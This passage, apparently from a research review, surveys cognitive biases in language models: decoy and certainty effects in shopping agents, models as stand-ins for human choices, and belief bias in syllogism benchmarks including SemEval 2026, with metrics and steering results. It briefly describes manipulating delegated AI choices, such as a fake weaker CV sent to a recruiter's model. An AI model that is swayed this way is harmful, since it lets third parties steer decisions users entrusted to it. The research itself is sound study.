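Reasoning reduced one influence and slightly increased the other, but individual results differed widely from the average. In Gemini 3.5 Flash, reasoning cut the share of preselected products from 84% to 48%, which removed the effect of preselection. Reasoning brings lottery choices closer to expected value, but that doesn't mean it also protects an agent from decoys.

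Other shopping experiments study the effects of order, price and persuasion, which could distort a decoy test. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 80,000 trials with 17 models, including GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Most trials offered two products. Order, ratings, prices and sales messages changed people's choices by 4 to 10 percentage points, but changed some of the agents' choices by more than 90. The researchers also ran a small experiment with three products, but adding a third product does not by itself make a decoy test.

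*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) describes a shopping test that randomises the layout, prices, ratings and badges. According to *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026), agents in that test chose products from the top half of the page 77% of the time. If adding a decoy moved the target from the second row to the first, the change in position alone could increase the target's sales.

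Strong preferences like Flan-T5's are a further problem because they leave a product's share no room to rise. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, avoid this by raising the promoted product's price until the model chooses it only half the time. They ran 113,472 trials with the order balanced. At equal prices, products promoted with each of six kinds of sales message were chosen at least 95% of the time, but the price increase that cancelled the message's effect ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%. An experimenter could measure a decoy's effect in the same way, by finding how much more the target can cost when the decoy is present.

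### When a model chooses for someone

A decoy effect in a model lets other people influence decisions that a user has delegated to it. Valkanova and Yordanov point out that an applicant could send a recruiter's model a second, weaker CV under a false name to make the real one look better. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* lists decoys as one of four ways sellers could exploit AI shoppers. It cites the 2023 study and a claim that decoys shift human choices by 20% to 30%. Both are weak evidence, since few of the 2023 scores clearly violated regularity and the average gain in the 1982 experiment was 9 percentage points. The hiring experiment would be better evidence.

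How much the user loses depends on how good the competitor was. The two nurses in the example are equally qualified by the employer's criteria, so a decoy that decides between them harms the rejected nurse but not the employer. The investment experiment suggests that models reliably recognise a better option. If so, decoys would mostly affect close decisions, where the user has little at stake. A seller who gains a few percentage points across thousands of such decisions may still earn a good deal.

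The certainty effect is harder to call a fault, because the right choice depends on the user. Someone who owes $3,000 in rent tomorrow may prefer a sure $3,000 to a gamble that pays more on average. Tak and colleagues found that reasoning models maximise expected gains unless prompted to do otherwise, which would be wrong for that user.

*Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026) describes a prompt that summarises prospect theory, including the certainty effect, and tells the model to avoid these mistakes "as a rational investor". A model could follow this instruction by turning down sure sums, which is no more rational than taking them. Telling it how much risk the user accepts would be more useful. Cherep and colleagues did something similar with shopping agents, giving them descriptions of users who were on a tight budget or willing to pay more for quality.

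People often get advice from a model but make the decision themselves. In the Behavioural Insights Team's *How can LLMs reduce our own biases* (2025), 3,793 British and American adults took several bias tests, including one for the decoy effect. Some had no AI assistant, some could open one, and some had one that encouraged them to reflect. Whether the assistant helped depended on its design and on the bias being tested.

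### Models as stand-ins for people

Some researchers use language models to predict how people will answer a survey or respond to a product. A model used this way should reproduce human biases. One that always maximised expected value would predict that nobody takes the sure 3,000, but 80% of Kahneman and Tversky's respondents took it.

Some evidence suggests that newer models match human choices less closely. Pilli and Nallur (2026), in *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings*, ran a preregistered test of framing and of the preference for leaving things as they are. They had 1,648 people make choices in a chatbot conversation, then had models predict each person's choices from the earlier conversation and demographic details. The GPT-4 family predicted the choices better than GPT-5 did and matched the human biases more closely. In Ge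 and colleagues' lottery experiment, the reasoning models also resembled people less than the chat models did.

A less rational model can still choose differently from people. In that experiment, the highest correlation between any leading model and people was 0.42, for Claude Haiku 4.5. Models can also show an effect in the same direction as people but of a different size. The grocery agents responded more strongly to both influences than people did in the original experiment. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026), every model chose premium products more often when the prompt suggested pleasure instead of practicality, as people do. Calling the purchase a special treat raised the rate by 248%. Paying with a gift card raised it by only 36%, although similar changes have substantial effects on people.

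Asking a model to act more human can exaggerate the result. When Tak and colleagues told models to feel even mild fear, the models never gambled, whatever the payout. Adjusting the models' internal activity instead gave more human-like patterns, but the effects were smaller and less reliable.

A harder test is to predict which individuals will change their choice. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) describes such a test for the decoy effect, using models that each represent a particular person and new products that could not have been in the training data. To stand in well for people, a model would also have to predict when the effect does not appear, as happened when people saw a lottery's chances on a wheel. A model that had only learned the textbook result would wrongly show the effect in that case.

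## Syllogism tests on newer models

The syllogisms in the 2023 test came from only 12 groups of arguments, too few to show which kinds of argument are difficult for models. *A Systematic Comparison of Syllogistic Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* (Eisape, Tessler and colleagues, 2023) compared people and models on each type of syllogism. The types that were difficult for models were a subset of those that are difficult for people, and models confidently made many of the same mistakes. Larger models did far better than people on some types. *Evaluating Large Language Models with NeuBAROCO* (2023) introduced a set of syllogisms in English and Japanese, taken from a test that Japanese researchers had used to study human reasoning. The first version had 375 problems, and *Exploring Reasoning Biases in Large Language Models Through Syllogism* (2024) expanded the set.

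### Covering every form

Each premise of a syllogism has one of four forms: "All A are B", "No A are B", "Some A are B" or "Some A are not B". Two premises can combine these forms in 16 ways, and the three categories can be arranged in four ways, which makes 64 types of premise pair. If every category has at least one member, 27 of the 64 support a valid conclusion. Evans and colleagues had used only pairs with one "No" premise and one "Some" premise.

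*How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi, 2025) covered all 64 types of syllogism. Each type was filled with ten sets of related categories, such as labradors, dogs and canines, and written in one version with a true conclusion and one with a false conclusion, making 1,280 syllogisms in total. "All canines are cats; all canines are dogs; therefore some dogs are cats" is valid but unbelievable. "No dogs are cats; no canines are cats; therefore some dogs are canines" is believable but invalid. The set includes all four combinations of validity and believability, so researchers can measure the effect of belief without the invented words that made the 2023 scores hard to interpret.

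For *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models Through Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, Valentino, Kim and colleagues (2025) generated about 16,000 arguments from a database of word meanings. Some of the sentences are odd as well as false, such as "All vegetations are institutions", so a model may react to the strange wording instead of the unbelievable claim.

SemEval, a series of competitions in language processing, made belief bias the subject of one of its 2026 tasks. Teams received 960 English syllogisms for training, labelled for validity and believability, and had to build systems to classify syllogisms by validity alone. The wording varies much more than in earlier sets. In one invalid argument, the premises are that not all canines are "aquatic creatures known as fish" and that no fish are mammals, and the conclusion is that every canine is a mammal. Two of the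 four subtasks use 12 languages, including Swahili, Bengali and Telugu, and two add irrelevant premises.

### Measuring the gap

These studies call the influence of belief a content effect. Bertolazzi and colleagues calculate it from a model's accuracy on the four kinds of argument:

content effect = ½ × [(valid, believable − valid, unbelievable) + (invalid, unbelievable − invalid, believable)].

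This is the same measure as the effect of belief in the 1983 results. The table shows results for two of Alibaba's Qwen models, answering directly and after written reasoning. The last three rows are calculated from the first four, weighting the four kinds of argument equally.

| | Qwen2.5-32B, direct | Qwen2.5-32B, reasoning | Qwen3-14B, direct | Qwen3-14B, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, believable | 100.0% | 98.7% | 97.3% | 95.3% |
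| Valid, unbelievable | 60.9% | 93.1% | 60.9% | 92.5% |
| Invalid, believable | 67.5% | 86.6% | 90.8% | 99.1% |
| Invalid, unbelievable | 98.0% | 100.0% | 97.1% | 99.9% |
| Average accuracy | 81.6% | 94.6% | 86.5% | 96.7% |
| Content effect, in points | 34.8 | 9.5 | 21.3 | 1.8 |
| Share of mistakes where logic and belief conflict | 97% | 94% | 90% | 64% |

For Qwen2.5's direct answers, the two differences are 39.1 (100.0 − 60.9) and 30.5 (98.0 − 67.5), which average 34.8. For Qwen3 with reasoning, the study reports 1.4, but the value calculated from its accuracies is 1.8.

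SemEval's measure is also called the content effect, but it is broader. It is the mean of two average accuracy gaps, one between believable and unbelievable arguments and the other between valid and invalid ones. A model that calls every argument valid gets 100% of the valid arguments right and 0% of the invalid ones, so its content effect is 50 by SemEval's formula but 0 by Bertolazzi and colleagues'. SemEval's formula also uses the size of each gap without its direction, so gaps in opposite directions add up instead of cancelling out. By this formula, Qwen3's score with reasoning would be 3.7, about twice the figure in the table.

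For the ranking, SemEval combined this with accuracy. Kartáč, Onderková and colleagues (2026), in *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, give the formula as

combined score = accuracy / (1 + ln(1 + content effect)).

Their own system had an accuracy of 95.29% and a content effect of 3.21 on the English test, so its combined score was 95.29 / (1 + ln 4.21), or about 39. The combined score is very sensitive to single mistakes near the top of its range. The English test has 191 questions, about 48 of each kind, so a system that gets only one wrong has a content effect of about 1. This lowers its combined score from 100 to 58, whatever caused the mistake.

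Kartáč and colleagues also calculated what a model with no bias would score. Suppose it has the same probability a of being right on every argument, and there are N arguments of each kind. Chance alone will make it do slightly better on some kinds than on others, and because SemEval ignores direction, these differences never average out to zero. The expected content effect is about

200 × √(a(1 − a) / (πN)).

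For a model that is 98% accurate, with 48 arguments of each kind, this comes to 2.3. In simulations, only four of the submissions to the English subtask had a content effect significantly different from an unbiased model's. Most differences in content effect on the leaderboard are therefore too small to interpret.

### Whether the gap closes as accuracy rises

As a model's accuracy approaches 100%, the difference between its accuracy on arguments where logic and belief agree and on arguments where they conflict must shrink to zero. When the four kinds of argument are equally common, Bertolazzi and colleagues' content effect can be at most twice the error rate, and it reaches that limit when every mistake is on an argument where logic and belief conflict. A model that is 98% accurate therefore can't have a gap of more than 4 points, however strongly belief influences it on harder questions.

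The share of mistakes that follow belief is more informative. It would be about half if belief had no influence. Written reasoning helped Qwen2.5 avoid mistakes and cut its content effect from 34.8 points to 9.5, but the share of its remaining mistakes that followed belief hardly changed, from 97% to 94%. For Qwen3 the share fell from 90% to 64%, though the second figure is imprecise because the model made so few mistakes with reasoning.

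This may explain why researchers disagree about whether written reasoning reduces belief bias. Bertolazzi and colleagues found significantly smaller content effects across their ten models when the models reasoned in writing. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that step-by-step answers often have the same bias as direct ones, as when a model rejects an argument because birds obviously aren't cows. Both findings can be true if reasoning makes mistakes less frequent but doesn't change the type of mistake. The second study also limited each answer to 512 tokens, far fewer than reasoning models often write.

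Accuracy on the English SemEval test is close to 100%. Muhamad, Lopo and colleagues (2026) found in *ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* that Google's Gemini 3 Flash judged 98.43% of the arguments correctly without any special method. Its content effect was 2.13, while an unbiased model of the same accuracy would average about 2.0. Muhamad and colleagues attribute two of its mistakes to believable conclusions and others to phrases such as "a number of". Repeated runs produced different mistakes. These results fit either no belief bias or a bias that appears only when the logic is harder.

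Gemini did worse on harder versions of the task. When the questions were in 12 languages, its accuracy was 96.87% and its content effect was 4.16. When irrelevant premises were added too, its accuracy fell to 86.98% and its content effect rose to 7.29. An unbiased model with 86.98% accuracy would average a content effect of about 5.5 on a test of this size, so much of the increase could be chance. Researchers would need a much larger test to tell whether belief bias returns on harder questions.

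Mistakes in the answer key also matter more when accuracy is high. Kartáč and colleagues examined 21 errors their system made on 500 training examples and found that the answer key was wrong in ten. In one, the premises were that all animals are flightless and all birds are animals, and the conclusion was that no birds can fly. The argument is valid, but it was labelled invalid. The organisers seem to have corrected such labels in the test set, but six of the system's ten test errors came from ambiguities, such as whether "It is not true that any flower is a plant" means that no flowers are plants or only that some are not.

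### Large gaps in other models

Some models trained to reason still don't reach accuracy near 100%. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh, 2025) tested 14 models on 160 syllogisms and compared their accuracy when logic and belief agree and when the two conflict.

| Model | Agree | Conflict | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
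| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100.0% | 99.2% | 0.8 |
| Qwen3-Next Thinking | 86.3% | 58.3% | 28.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 82.0% | 35.2% | 46.8 |

Twelve of the 14 models were more accurate when logic and belief agreed, and the average gap was 10.8 points. More accurate models tended to have smaller gaps, as expected, since higher accuracy leaves less room for a gap.

However, these gaps may not measure belief. Half of the 160 syllogisms use nonsense words, and Poddar and colleagues labelled their conclusions unbelievable. Valid nonsense arguments therefore count as conflicts between logic and belief, and invalid ones count as agreement. A model that judged every real-word argument correctly but called every nonsense argument invalid would get all 82 "agree" items right but only 40 of the 78 "conflict" items. Its gap would be 49 points, even though belief had no influence on its answers. Leaving out the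 nonsense items would measure belief bias better.

A related bias appears in tasks harder than syllogisms. *DERELAB* (2026) tests whether models revise a conclusion when new evidence counts against it. In 17 of 19 combinations of model and reasoning type, the models showed a significant confirmation bias, a tendency to stick with the earlier conclusion. Several models correctly said that the new evidence weakened the conclusion but still answered that the conclusion followed. Extended reasoning reduced the bias in Qwen3-32B. These results show that good performance on simple logic need not carry over to harder tasks, but not that the same models would fail on difficult syllogisms, because revising a conclusion is a different task from judging validity.

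### A different interaction from people's

Belief usually affects people's acceptance of invalid arguments more than their acceptance of valid ones. In the two Qwen models' direct answers, the effect was larger for valid arguments. Belief changed Qwen2.5's acceptance by 39 points for valid arguments and 31 for invalid ones, and Qwen3's by 36 and 6. Both models often rejected valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions, but Qwen3 seldom accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions.

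Comparing acceptance rates can mislead, as it can with people, but the difference in Qwen3 remains when accuracy is measured by d′, from signal detection theory. Its d′ is about 3.3 for believable conclusions and 2.2 for unbelievable ones. Under the standard signal detection model, a general readiness to accept believable conclusions would not produce this difference. In Trippas and colleagues' meta-analysis, people were about equally accurate with both kinds of conclusion.

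False premises may partly explain this, as they could in the 2023 test. If a model calls an argument invalid because a premise is false, such as "All canines are cats", it will make mistakes mainly on valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions, as Qwen3 did.

When Qwen2.5 reasoned in writing, the effect of belief was 6 points for valid arguments and 13 for invalid ones. People also show a larger effect for invalid arguments, but the Qwen2.5 result depends on only about two dozen mistakes. Lampinen and colleagues had found the same pattern in three of five earlier models. Models therefore share no single pattern, and a model's pattern can change when it reasons in writing. The Qwen results cover all 64 types of premise pair, whereas the classic human result came from very few, so a proper comparison would give people the same questions.

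### Where validity and believability overlap inside a model

As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Researchers can treat each list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions and look for directions in that space that correspond to concepts. To find a validity direction, Bertolazzi and colleagues averaged the activations just before a model answered "valid" and subtracted the average of those just before it answered "invalid". They found a plausibility direction in the same way, by asking the model whether the conclusions were true or false on their own.

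In the two Qwen models, the cosine similarity between the two directions was 0.48 to 0.64, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The validity direction had little similarity to the directions for harmless versus harmful requests and for broader versus narrower categories, with values between −0.17 and 0.13.

The researchers tested whether the overlap affects answers by changing the model's activations as it ran, a method called steering. In some later layers, adding or subtracting the plausibility direction reversed many of the model's judgments of validity, and doing the same with the validity direction reversed many of its judgments of truth. This worked in fewer layers of Qwen3-14B, the less biased of the two models.

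Bertolazzi and colleagues also compared the overlap with the content effect across ten models, both kinds of prompt and several wordings, for 57 observations. When the cosine similarity was 0.1 higher, the content effect was about 5.6 points larger. But the overlap can't be the whole explanation, because it was about the same with and without written reasoning, although reasoning greatly reduced the bias. They examined only the activations just before the final answer, so they could have missed what reasoning changes earlier.

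"Valid" and "true" are both words of approval, so the two directions could overlap partly because each includes a general tendency to say yes. Steering with either would then change both kinds of answer. Neither comparison task clearly rules this out, since calling a category broader isn't a form of agreement. A useful further control would be yes-or-no questions about something unrelated to truth.

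Bertolazzi and colleagues suggest that models learn the association from their training text, because valid arguments in most texts also have true premises. They did not test this, but an experimenter could do so by training models on text with different proportions of valid arguments from false premises.

### Reducing the bias

If models confuse the two judgments, moving their activations away from the true-or-false task might help. Bertolazzi and colleagues took the average activations when a model was judging validity, subtracted the average when it was judging truth, and added 1.5 times the difference at one layer. The content effect of Qwen2.5-32B's direct answers fell from 34.8 points to 7.2, but its accuracy rose only from 81.6% to 82.2%. The model made almost as many mistakes as before, but they no longer followed belief so closely. For Qwen3-14B, they report that the content effect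 fell from 21.3 points to 4.3 and accuracy rose from 86.54% to 96.70%. The 96.70% figure is identical to the accuracy for written reasoning, so it may be a copying error.

Valentino and colleagues calculated a direction by subtracting the average activations that led to wrong answers from the average that led to correct ones, then added a multiple of it to the model's activations. They report each model's results with the multiple that worked best, so these figures are best cases. The content effects use SemEval's broader definition.

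| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Content effect before | Content effect after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 58.2% | 73.6% | 44.0 | 6.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.3% | 85.1% | 30.8 | 14.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 85.0% | 83.3% | 8.5 | 1.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 88.9% | 89.9% | 5.4 | 1.0 |

Adding the same vector to the activations for every question did not help Llama 3.2 3B or Qwen2.5 3B, because it made them better at valid arguments and worse at invalid ones, or the reverse, depending on the vector's sign. Valentino and colleagues therefore chose the sign for each question by comparing the model's activations with those for labelled training examples. They steered one way if most of the nearest examples were valid and the other way if most were invalid. With this method, Llama 3.2 3B's accuracy rose from 77.8% to 92.6%, and its content effect fell from 17.5 to 4.0.

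This shows that the activations contain information about validity that the model doesn't fully use. It is weaker evidence that steering improves the model's reasoning, because the comparison with labelled examples in effect classifies the argument before steering pushes the model towards that classification.

Steering had small side effects on most models. It made Llama and Qwen slightly worse at predicting ordinary text. The correction was found with syllogisms, and on a different test of deduction it raised Llama 3.2 1B's accuracy by 4 points and Qwen2.5 7B's by about 3, but lowered Gemma 2 9B's by 10.

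Several SemEval teams reduced the influence of belief by removing the arguments' content. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *dutirshlee at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on arguments that used placeholders for real categories. The model was 96.34% accurate, with a content effect of 2.15, no more than an unbiased model of that accuracy would show by chance. Shaikh, Naqi and colleagues (2026), in *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, added a penalty for bias to the training.

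Other teams judged validity without the language model. Muhamad and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash rewrite each argument with letters for its categories, and a simple program then looked up whether that form was valid. The system was 100% accurate in English, with a content effect of zero. Fu, He and colleagues (2026) also achieved a perfect score in English by looking up forms in a table. These results show that a model can reliably extract an argument's form, but they don't show that it can ignore belief when it has to judge validity.

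Kartáč and colleagues tested the two abilities separately in Qwen3 4B Thinking, a small reasoning model, on 500 syllogisms.

| Who judges validity | Accuracy | Content effect |
|---|---|---|
| The model, from the original text | 84.2% | 14.7 |
| The model, after translating the text into logical formulas | 79.2% | 20.2 |
| A theorem prover, from the model's formulas | 95.8% | 2.3 |

The formulas kept category names such as "computer", so what the model had learned about those categories could still influence it. Translating into logic did not reduce the bias on its own, but giving the formulas to a program that ignores the meaning of the names did.

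Such systems depend on an accurate translation. Muhamad and colleagues' method judged 90.6% of arguments correctly when they were in 12 languages and contained irrelevant premises, compared with 87.0% for Gemini alone. Some of the method's errors arose because Gemini chose an irrelevant sentence as a premise, so the program judged the wrong argument.
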